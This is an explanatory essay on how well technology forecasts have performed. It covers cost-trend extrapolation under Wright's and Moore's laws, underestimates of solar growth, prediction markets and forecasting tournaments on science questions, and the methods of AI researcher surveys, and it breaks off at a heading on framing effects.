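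Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of output changes. If cumulative solar output slowed to 7% growth a year, it would take about ten years to double. Wright's law would then predict a 23% fall in cost over the decade, while Moore's law would still predict about 70%. The difference also matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. Wright's law suggests that buying more panels now will make later ones cheaper, but this is true only if production causes the fall in cost. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this, and falling costs may partly cause the rise in production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

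### Testing the rules on past data

To backtest a forecasting rule, researchers fit it using only data from before a chosen past date, then compare its forecasts with what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It measured progress by inflation-adjusted unit cost. The formulas included Moore's law, Wright's law, a rule based on annual output alone, and two combinations of rules.

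Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. More elaborate formulas did not forecast better. One that combined time and cumulative output fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

In their forecast for the cost of home solar electricity, the typical error grew from a factor of two for 2020 to a factor of about five for 2030. Using data ending in 2009, they projected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

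These comparisons favor Wright's law because the researchers used actual future output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly better than Moore's law when Lafond and colleagues tested both on 51 technologies. Forecasting the cost in a particular year with Wright's law also requires forecasting output, so Moore's law is simpler and probably about as accurate as long as output keeps growing steadily.

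### Why the error grows with lead time

Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line through the whole history of log cost, which assumes that cost returns to the line after an unusually expensive year. Solar costs had risen shortly before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive, so the forecast began with a sharp drop back to the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead treated log cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by the usual amount μ plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new level, so shocks accumulate.

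The size of the forecast error depends on the standard deviation of the yearly shocks (s), the lead time in years (t), and the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has seen (m).

1. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the m past changes. Each contains a shock with variance s², so the average has variance s²/m.
2. The forecast extends this estimate for t years, which multiplies the error in μ by t. The variance from this source is therefore t² × s²/m.
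3. Each of the t future years adds a shock of its own, which contributes a further variance of t × s².
4. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

variance of the forecast error = s²(t + t²/m)

If s is 0.15, roughly the value for solar panels, and a forecaster uses 15 past changes to look ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/15) = 0.375. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.61. Because the error is in log cost, it corresponds to a factor of e^0.61, or about 1.8, in either direction. If the trend is a fall of 10% a year, the central forecast is 37% of today's price, and about two-thirds of the probability lies between 20% and 68%. There is a 5% chance that the price will be higher than today's.

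The next table gives the size of one standard error, as a factor in cost, for the same yearly shocks.

| Past changes observed | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

A longer data history improves a five-year forecast only a little, because future shocks cause most of the error. It helps a great deal at twenty years, since a small mistake in the slope grows with the lead time. The two sources of error contribute equally when the lead time is as long as the history.

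Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts on 53 technologies, at lead times of up to 20 years. They based each forecast on only six years of data (five yearly changes) to make as many forecasts as possible. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, which makes a short history a less reliable guide to the trend than it would be if yearly shocks were independent.

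To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond added a term that links each year's shock to the one before. They chose its strength, 0.63, to match the errors they had observed, whereas direct estimates from the cost data averaged about 0.25. Matching the overall size of the errors is therefore not independent evidence for the model. The fit at nearly all twenty lead times is more impressive, because it used a single value. With this correction, the standard error in the ten-year example rises from 0.61 to about 0.82, which corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in cost.

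The choice of technologies also makes extrapolation look better than it would have been in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole records, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster working partway through those records could not have known which technologies to drop. The database draws on whatever cost series researchers had published, and many of its chemicals come from a single 1972 book. Even among the improving technologies, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast when predicting more than about 11 years ahead.

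### Trend models against experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with the actual costs. The expert forecasts came from elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. The others came from four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, using only data available at the time. Lead times were at most ten years.

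The models' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' medians for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the climate research centres involved. The models' 90% ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. For 2030, the experts again gave narrower ranges than the models in most cases, which suggests that the experts' overconfidence explains part of the gap in accuracy.

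Both methods gave medians above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. If so, the five errors are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. The researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts, because they studied only a few, closely related technologies.

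Other expert surveys of energy costs have missed in the same way. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports that 163 wind power specialists surveyed in 2015 gave a median forecast of a 24–30% fall in costs by 2030. Costs fell so much faster that experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs about 50% lower than the 2015 survey had, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. Battery forecasts were further off. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that together put the price of a battery pack at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024.

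One explanation is social pressure. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, in *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. A forecaster who only extends a trend line has less reason to worry about how the forecast will sound.

### Two decades of cautious solar forecasts

The solar forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* are probably the best-known series of technology forecasts that repeatedly missed in the same direction. According to pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), the forecasts in every edition since 2002 had been too low.

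Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how this happened. The agency's central scenario assumed that the amount of solar capacity installed each year would stay near its latest level. When installations grew, the next edition again assumed little further growth from the new, higher level. If installations are growing by 30% a year, a flat forecast is too low by a factor of 3.7 after five years. The agency was in effect applying the "no change" rule to yearly installations, which had been growing for decades.

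The agency's scenarios describe what would follow from particular policies, not necessarily the most likely future. Governments kept adding support for solar, so scenarios that left out future policies were likely to be too low. Even the agency's most ambitious scenarios were far too low, according to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), which describes a study of all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022. The study found the agency's projections of total energy demand largely accurate. Demand changes slowly, so this is probably more because it is easier to predict than because the agency used a better method.

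Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to peak at 120–125 gigawatts through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020, despite the pandemic. BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that 124–157 gigawatts would be installed in 2021, and later raised that range to 160–209. Short-term forecasts made during the pandemic were also wrong. In May 2020 the IEA expected the pandemic to hit renewable energy hard, but a year later it had raised its forecast for 2021 by nearly 40%, as Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reports.

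Forecasts of solar costs were also too cautious. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections from the large energy-economy models that inform climate policy. On average, the projections had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had them falling by as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection. Continuing the earlier trend of about 10% a year would have predicted a fall of about 65%, which is still too cautious but much closer.

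Way and colleagues blame assumptions that modellers built in without good evidence. Some models capped how fast renewable energy could grow, and many set a floor below which costs could never fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Costs must have some floor, but the modellers had no reliable way to locate it.

By 2025 the industry was installing about 600 gigawatts a year, a level the IEA had once said climate goals would require, according to pv magazine. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the agency's 2025 outlook has additions averaging 540–650 gigawatts a year up to 2035, which is again close to a flat line. The forecast may be right this time, since growth has to slow eventually, but the agency's record gives little reason to trust its timing.

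### Where extrapolation fails

Extrapolation needs past data, and new technologies have little or none. The table above shows how much a short record reduces accuracy, but the formula understates the problem because it assumes the forecaster knows which rule to use. For equipment that makes hydrogen from water, *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that defensible versions of Wright's law give materially different forecasts even with the same fall in cost per doubling. The forecast depends, for example, on whether production in one region lowers costs in another. Experts may be the only source of forecasts for such technologies, as they largely were for the hydrogen and carbon-capture questions in the 2022 tournament.

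A trend can also run into limits. Individual technologies usually follow an S-curve, with slow early progress, then rapid improvement, then a plateau. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends such as Moore's law as a series of overlapping S-curves, in which each new technique takes over as the last one levels off. Extending the trend therefore assumes that another technique will arrive in time. This assumption was safer than usual for computer chips, because the industry used Moore's law to plan its research and so worked to keep the trend going.

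A trend can end when the forces behind it change. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar has since, then levelled off, so extrapolating its growth in 1980 would have produced a far too optimistic forecast. The cost of building US coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond. Energy forecasters have sometimes been too optimistic about new technology, so the solar record alone cannot show which way the next forecast will err.

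A cost trend can only give a date for reaching a particular cost. Dividing the standard error in log cost by the yearly rate of change gives a rough error in years. For solar panels in the ten-year example, that is 0.61/0.10, or about six years. Transistor costs in Farmer and Lafond's data have larger yearly shocks, with s about 0.24, but fall much faster, by about 0.50 a year in log cost. With the same history and lead time, the forecast cost is uncertain by a factor of 2.7, but the date by only about two years. Where progress is fast, even a large error in the forecast level shifts the date only slightly, which may be another reason why computing forecasts did so well in the older studies.

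Reaching a given cost is rarely the event people care about. Farmer and Lafond considered a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much and never gets cheaper. If solar prices fall 10% a year, solar catches up after about 11 years. Their simple formula for forecast error, based on 33 past price changes, gives about a 5% chance that solar is cheaper after five years and a 14% chance that it is still more expensive after twenty. When solar power becomes common also depends on installation, storage, grids and politics, not just panel price. Trend lines for AI systems have the same problem, because scoring well on a benchmark is not the same as doing a job.

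Extrapolating deployment directly avoids that step, but Farmer and Lafond warned that output is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. They noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and calculated that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if this continued. They offered the figure as a challenge to sceptics, without error estimates. In late 2026 solar still supplies only a few per cent of the world's energy, so the extrapolation was much too high, though the official forecasts were much too low.

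## Markets and tournaments on science and technology, 1990 to 2023

The 1960s panels and the solar forecasters lost nothing when they were wrong, and few stated probabilities that could be scored. From 1990, a few researchers and then a US intelligence agency tried to correct both faults by setting up markets in which people bet on scientific and technical questions, and tournaments that scored people's stated probabilities.

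### Hanson's proposal

Robin Hanson, then an AI researcher and later an economist, thought universities rewarded people for telling a good story more than for being right. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed markets on disputed scientific questions, with odds that journalists and funders would treat as the current consensus. He called these markets "idea futures".

One of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, whose 1915 theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed until the 1960s. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, implying that he had at least a 20% chance of being right. Geologists who thought the theory impossible would have had to bet against it or leave his estimate publicly unchallenged.

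In another example, a foundation wants to know the neutrino's mass, so it subsidises a market instead of choosing a laboratory to fund. The market price implies a 5% chance that the mass is above some threshold. A laboratory spends $300,000 measuring it, finds that the chance is at most 0.1%, and bets against a high mass before publishing. When the price falls to 0.7%, the laboratory sells its bets for a profit of $400,000. The foundation's subsidy pays for this, because few people would knowingly trade against a laboratory with secret results.

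The Wegener example also shows the main difficulty with markets on long-term questions, which is finding buyers who will care about the question for decades. Hanson imagined a panel of geologists ruling on the theory a century later, so Wegener could have profited sooner only by selling his bets to other people as opinion shifted.

### The Foresight Exchange and other early markets

Gambling laws blocked real-money versions in most countries, so the first markets used play money. In 1994 a discussion group at the University of Calgary read one of Hanson's articles and built a web game based on it, according to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*. The game had about 30 users within a month of its September test release and over 600 by April 1995. It later became the Foresight Exchange, where players could write their own claims and bet on them. Hanson's *Idea Futures* reports more than 1,500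 players and 200 questions.

Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001) found in *Extracting collective probabilistic forecasts from Web games* that the exchange's prices were reliable indicators of developments in science and technology. Claims priced at 20 cents on the dollar came true about 20% of the time, and claims priced at 80 cents about 80% of the time, according to Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts, Closing Up Nine Points*. The prices were well calibrated, but Pennock's team took them from 30 days before each claim expired. By then traders often know whether a product has shipped or an experiment has worked, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made years ahead.

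Hanson thought the odds on play-money markets were often too optimistic. This is compatible with Pennock's result if the optimism was mostly in claims that had not yet expired. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, ran a market at its annual members' meeting that included a claim that someone would upload a human mind to a computer before 2030. The institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associate's Gathering* (2000) lists the price as 20–60%, meaning that buyers would pay no more than 20 and sellers would accept no less than 60. That gap was too wide to give a usable probability.

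In Britain, which allowed bets on subjects other than sport, the bookmaker Ladbrokes and the magazine New Scientist offered odds in 2004 on five scientific breakthroughs by 2010, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science* (2005). Ladbrokes opened at 500 to 1 against the detection of gravitational waves, then cut the odds sharply when people who knew the field placed bets. Physicists first detected the waves in September 2015, about five years after the deadline. The informed bettors lost their money, but they were right that 500 to 1 was very generous for a detection that came that soon.

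Hanson expected real money to improve accuracy a great deal. *Prediction Markets* compared a play-money site with a real-money site on the same American football games and found them about equally accurate. Football may be a poor guide to technology, though, since thousands of fans study the games for fun and learn the result within days. Fewer people would research obscure technical questions for points.

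### How a market sets a price

On an ordinary exchange, a trade requires a buyer and a seller who accept the same price, and many questions attract too few traders for this to work. If one engineer knows that a project is failing and everyone else knows they have no information about it, nobody will take the other side of the engineer's bet, so the price never reflects what the engineer knows. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the thin market problem.

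Hanson's solution was an automated trader that always offers to buy or sell, called the logarithmic market scoring rule. The version that follows uses the formulas in Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*. Each "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and each "no" share pays $1 if it does not. If traders hold y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the total they have paid in follows from the cost function

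C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where b is a number the organiser chooses, called the liquidity parameter. A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of a "yes" share is

price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet.

1. Before the first trade, C = 100 × ln(2) = 69.3, and the price is 50%.
2. A trader buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.4.
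3. The trader pays 97.4 − 69.3, or about $28.10, an average of 56 cents a share.
4. The price is now e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or about 62%.

If the event happens, the trader collects $50, for a profit of $21.90. Otherwise the trader loses the $28.10. A trader who believes the chance is 62% should stop buying at this point, because the next share would cost as much as it is worth on average.

The profit also equals b times the improvement in the log score. Moving the forecast from 50% to 62.2% raises the logarithm of the probability given to "yes" by 0.219, and multiplying by b = 100 gives $21.90. Each trader is in effect paid for how much they improve the forecast, or charged for how much they worsen it. Because the log score is proper, a trader who ignores later trades does best by moving the price to their true belief.

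The organiser pays for this service and can lose at most b × ln(2) on a yes-or-no question. The choice of b also determines how far a given purchase moves the price.

| Liquidity parameter b | Cost of 50 "yes" shares | Price afterwards | Organiser's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $43.14 | 99.3% | $6.93 |
| 100 | $28.09 | 62.2% | $69.31 |
| 1,000 | $25.31 | 51.2% | $693.15 |

One careless trader can push the price to an extreme if b is small, but a knowledgeable trader needs a lot of money to move it if b is large.

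Prices near 0% or 100% are also unreliable because traders can have little incentive to correct them. With the liquidity parameter b at 100, a trader who is certain of "yes" must pay about $230 to move the price from 90% to 99%, for a profit of about $9.50, or 4%. That is a poor return if the payout is years away. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, find that prices contain a discount for money locked up until settlement.

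### The ACE tournament and superforecasters

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) from 2011 to 2015. Competing research teams recruited volunteers and sent IARPA daily probabilities on questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

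The project signed up more than 2,000 people for the tournament and randomly assigned them to training in probability, training in scenario analysis or no training. It also randomly assigned them to forecast alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in teams or on a prediction market. After the first year it picked the top 2%, about 60 people, called them superforecasters and put them in teams of 12.

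Picking the best of a large group always catches some lucky people, whose scores should fall the next year. Most superforecasters stayed near the top in later years, so much of their advantage was skill, although working with other strong forecasters probably also helped. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, their average IQ was just under 115, about the 80th percentile, and knowledge of world affairs predicted accuracy about as well as IQ did. Unlike intelligence analysts, they had no access to secret information.

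Tetlock reported that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. This is the best evidence from the tournament that their skill extends to longer lead times, but 300 days is much shorter than the lead time of most technology milestones.

ACE also compared markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities, revise them whenever they like and get Brier scores. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported results for 261 questions and more than 2,400 people over two seasons. The market beat a plain average of the poll's forecasts in both seasons. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then corrected the average for miscalibration. An average of many forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, because each person knows only part of the relevant evidence.

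The polls had their largest advantage over the markets early in long-running questions, and questions about technology milestones spend most of their time in this early stage. Who made the forecasts mattered more than how they were collected. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that elite forecasters beat a crowd three times larger in both polls and markets, by much more than the difference between the two methods.

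Very few of the ACE questions concerned technology. Campbell (2015), in *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes a radio report that they ranged from Venezuelan gas subsidies to North Korean politics. When a question did touch on technology, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device, the answer depended mainly on what a government would decide. ACE therefore provides almost no data on whether people who forecast politics and economics well over a few months can also forecast inventions years ahead.

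### SciCast

To fill that gap, IARPA funded SciCast, a play-money market on science and technology. Hanson and colleagues at George Mason University started it in 2013 to replace DAGGRE, their market on world events, which had been an ACE entry. DAGGRE had about 300 users a month and 100 questions at a time, and they planned for SciCast to have ten times as many of each (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*).

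SciCast's questions covered products, research programmes and laboratory results. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* gives examples, including when someone would demonstrate a working nanoscale graphene antenna and whether a US defence project on mobile hotspots would enter its third phase by June 2015. Another was the price of the consumer version of Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, at its general release. Google stopped selling the early version in January 2015 and never released a consumer one, so that question had no answer.

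Users could also link questions. For example, a forecaster might raise the chance of commercial drone deliveries if regulators approve drone flights, and lower it if they don't. If the price is 50%, b is 100 and the forecaster moves it to 80% in one case and 20% in the other, the most they can lose on each bet is about 92 points. Regulators can't both approve and refuse, so at most one bet can lose, and about 92 points are enough to cover both. A simple system would set aside 183. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) describes methods that calculate the true worst case, so that users can bet the remaining points elsewhere.

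SciCast attracted more than 10,000 participants, but many were not very active. Laskey and colleagues reported about 200 forecasts a day on about 800 questions, or one per question every four days on average. Small payments for taking part caused short bursts of activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014 to March 2015 the organisers offered Amazon vouchers for accuracy, worth $2,250 to each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 to each of the next 135.

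IARPA said independent tests found SciCast up to 40% better than existing accuracy benchmarks. Three years after the project ended, its leader, Charles Twardy, reported in *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (2018) that the average error on 619 completed questions was 0.3, or 0.1 when there were prizes, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Twardy did not name the error measure, but a coin toss scores 0.5 on both the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 and the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

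A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 is a 40% reduction, so IARPA's figure may come from the same comparison. If so, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss is easy to beat when many questions are about unlikely events. The 0.1 figure with prizes suggests that the vouchers helped, but Twardy did not show that the prize questions were as hard as the rest.

The score also leaves out about half of SciCast's questions. Twardy counted 1,200 variables and 619 completed questions, which must have been those with the shortest lead times. At its launch in January 2014, the market gave just over a 50% chance that Amazon would deliver a package by drone by the end of 2017, according to George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014). Amazon made its first drone delivery in December 2016, in England, but SciCast had closed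 well over a year earlier, so the question was never scored.

SciCast closed because IARPA's main funding ended in 2015. The organisers hoped to reopen that autumn with a new sponsor, but had not done so as of January 2016, according to the encyclopaedia article *SciCast*. Metaculus had started by December 2015, when *Scientific prediction markets* (2015), on the AAVSO astronomers' forum, introduced it as a site for predictions on scientific and technical questions.

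### Markets on whether experiments will replicate

Hanson's proposal had its clearest success in psychology. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), the economist Anna Dreber was telling friends that she doubted a psychology finding when one of them, Thomas Pfeiffer, brought up Hanson's paper. In 2012 they approached Brian Nosek, whose Reproducibility Project was repeating published psychology experiments to see if the results held up.

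Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues gave researchers money to trade on whether experiments would replicate, meaning that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Their 2015 paper covers 41 completed replications. Market prices correctly predicted 29 of the outcomes (71%), counting a price above 50% as a prediction that the experiment would replicate. The average answer in a survey of the same researchers before trading was right 58% of the time.

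Only 16 of the 41 findings replicated, so someone who always predicted failure would have been right 61% of the time. The market was right about only four more findings than that, and the survey did slightly worse than always predicting failure. Traders also overestimated the replication rate, with an average price of 55% when 39% replicated. In a similar project on 18 economics experiments, the average price was 75% and 61% replicated.

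In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled this project with three later ones, for a total of 103 findings, about half of which replicated. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys about two-thirds of the time, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few findings. Market prices and survey averages were almost equally correlated with the outcomes, at 0.58 and 0.56. Most of the useful information was therefore already in the survey answers, which are much cheaper to collect.

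Gordon and colleagues also found that results with stronger original statistical evidence were more likely to replicate. Forecasters can use the strength of that evidence on every question, much as they can use a cost trend for solar panels. Researchers who have read many psychology papers have also seen many typical weak results and can recognise others.

Markets on experiments have done badly when traders had no earlier result from the same design to judge. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to bet on 22 hypotheses that a US defence programme was testing with new experimental designs. Neither the market, in which 39 people traded, nor a survey predicted the results well.

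### Clinical trials and Covid-19 vaccines

The people who run clinical trials have forecast them badly, even though trials seem well suited to forecasting. Researchers register the main outcome in advance, thousands of trials finish every year, and success rates have been published for many kinds of treatment.

In a 2022 study, Daniel Benjamin, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues asked the lead researchers of newly registered trials to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes for their own trials, and 740 replied. Their average Brier score was 0.25 for whether the trial would meet its main goal, the same as always answering 50%. It was 0.38 for whether the trial would recruit enough patients and 0.52 for whether it would finish on time, both much worse than always answering 50%. The researchers were too optimistic about all three outcomes. They gave higher probabilities to the trials that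 succeeded, but their optimism cancelled out the benefit to their scores.

Personal interest is probably not the whole explanation. Atanasov, Kimmelman and colleagues asked 71 neurology experts to forecast three trials that were about to end, and the researchers involved in the trials did about as well as the independent experts. The combined forecasts did worse than an uninformative guess on a stroke trial, and about as well as one on trials in multiple sclerosis and motor neurone disease. Three trials are too few to judge the experts' general skill, but these results give no sign that expert knowledge of a disease helps much in forecasting its trials.

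Forecasts of Covid-19 vaccines, by contrast, were too pessimistic. In June 2020 Kimmelman's group asked 28 vaccine specialists when a vaccine would be available to the general public in the US or Canada. Their typical best guess was September or October 2021, and their typical earliest plausible date was June 2021. Every American adult was eligible for a vaccine by 19 April 2021, about two months before that earliest date.

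Thomas McAndrew and colleagues collected monthly forecasts from vaccine experts and trained forecasters between July and September 2020 and combined them into one distribution. The combined forecast was accurate about when the US regulator would approve a vaccine, which happened in December 2020, but underestimated how effective the approved vaccines would be. These forecasts were made later than the specialists', when large trials were starting, and were about approval instead of general availability. The results are compatible, since forecasters could see approval coming within months, while general availability also depended on manufacturing and distribution.

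The specialists had good reason for caution, since the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. But governments paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had finished, and companies ran stages in parallel that normally follow one another. Earlier vaccines had been developed with ordinary funding and urgency, so anyone who used them as a baseline needed to ask how much of the usual delay came from biology and how much from waiting for funds and permission.

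### LK-99

On 22 July 2023 a South Korean team posted two papers claiming that the compound LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, and all the confirmed ones need extreme cold or very high pressure. Within days, people on the play-money site Manifold and the real-money site Polymarket were trading on whether the claim would hold up.

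Prices rose to roughly even odds in the first days of August, after a video from a Chinese laboratory appeared to show a sample partly levitating and a theoretical study found electronic features that might favour superconductivity. Neither demonstrated zero resistance. By the middle of August, prices had fallen to a few per cent, and laboratories had shown that an impurity, copper sulphide, explained the sudden drop in resistance and that pure crystals of the compound were insulators.

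The market reached the right answer in about three weeks, but by then anyone who read the laboratory reports had the same answer. The price before the evidence arrived is a more useful test, though one event isn't enough to tell whether a price of 25% or 50% was reasonable.

Earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity had a very poor record, so a trader relying on history would have started with a probability of a few per cent and needed strong evidence to go much higher. The early August prices suggest that many traders gave this history too little weight. On Manifold, some may also have bet on the more exciting outcome because losing play money mattered little to them. Still, the markets gave the public a probability that changed every hour, while most news reports could only say that scientists disagreed.

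### Why one-off milestones are harder

Replication markets covered many similar questions, each with a definite answer within a year or two. Traders could use the typical replication rate and the strength of the original evidence, and researchers could check prices against outcomes. A first drone delivery or mind upload has no such set of past cases. Forecasters must choose a comparison, such as earlier vaccines for a new vaccine. They can choose badly, and they learn little about that choice from a single outcome.

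Many similar cases and a clear outcome aren't enough for accurate forecasts, as the clinical trials show. The lead researchers could have looked up how often comparable trials recruit on time and used that rate. Most people who run a project think about its own plan instead, which is a likely reason for the researchers' poor scores. Tournaments help because participants repeatedly learn how far off they were. ACE's participants got this feedback on dozens of questions a year, while a researcher who runs one trial every five years gets almost none.

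Lead time has a different effect, because much of a market's accuracy comes from new information. The Foresight Exchange's calibration was measured using prices a month before the deadline, and the LK-99 price fell when laboratories published their results. For a milestone ten years away, most of the useful information doesn't exist yet. Traders also have less reason to look for what does exist, since a correct bet takes years to pay out.

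Few long-range technology forecasts from markets have been scored, mainly because the markets did not last long enough. SciCast ran for about two years, so it could settle almost no questions with a longer lead time. Scoring ten-year forecasts would have required a market to keep its records, users and funding for ten years, and no science market of the 1990s or 2010s with thousands of users published a scored set of such forecasts.

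## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

A survey of AI researchers that began in 2016 now has ten-year forecasts that have come due.

Before 2016, most dated forecasts of human-level AI came from people who chose to publish one. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of these forecasts. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts. A date about 20 years away is close enough to interest readers, but few of them will hold the author to it.

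The philosopher Émile Torres cited the poor record of expert predictions as a reason to doubt a later survey, according to the news site BreezyScroll. But the 2012 study is weak evidence about surveys. Someone who expects human-level AI in 200 years has little reason to publish a prediction, so published dates are probably too early on average. A survey can avoid this bias by asking everyone in a field.

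### Whom the organisers asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and its results came out in 2026. It had 1,580 respondents, according to *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. They used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, then expanded to five conferences and a journal in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that they found addresses for 92% of these researchers and reached about 18,500 people, excluding failed deliveries. They offered payment to one of two random pilot groups, compared the response rates, and then offered everyone $50. Of the people contacted, 15% answered at least one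 question.

A 15% response rate leaves room for bias, since people who care most about the subject may be the most likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The organisers also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to answer. Those in this group who did answer expected human-level AI sooner, so a more representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

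### How answers become a forecast

Respondents estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. In 2023, each respondent gave estimates for four tasks. Each respondent also estimates when AI will reach one of two broader milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

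The organisers turn the answers into a single forecast in three steps.

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them say how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will happen within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The organisers fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero on the survey date, and two numbers fix its shape.
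3. They average everyone's probabilities for each year. The year in which the average reaches 50% becomes the headline date.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the fitting method often matched two of a person's three answers and ignored the third, because a curve with two parameters usually cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors badly distort some individual forecasts, but replacing the curves with ones that match every answer barely changes the combined result.

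The averaging matters much more. Suppose three people give a milestone a 1%, 5% and 90% chance by 2040. The average is 32%, but the middle answer is 5%. Many respondents are close to certain one way or the other, so a confident minority raises the average considerably for early years. In later years, people who remain doubtful pull the average below the middle answer. The headline date therefore differs from the date the typical researcher gave.

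### Framing effects

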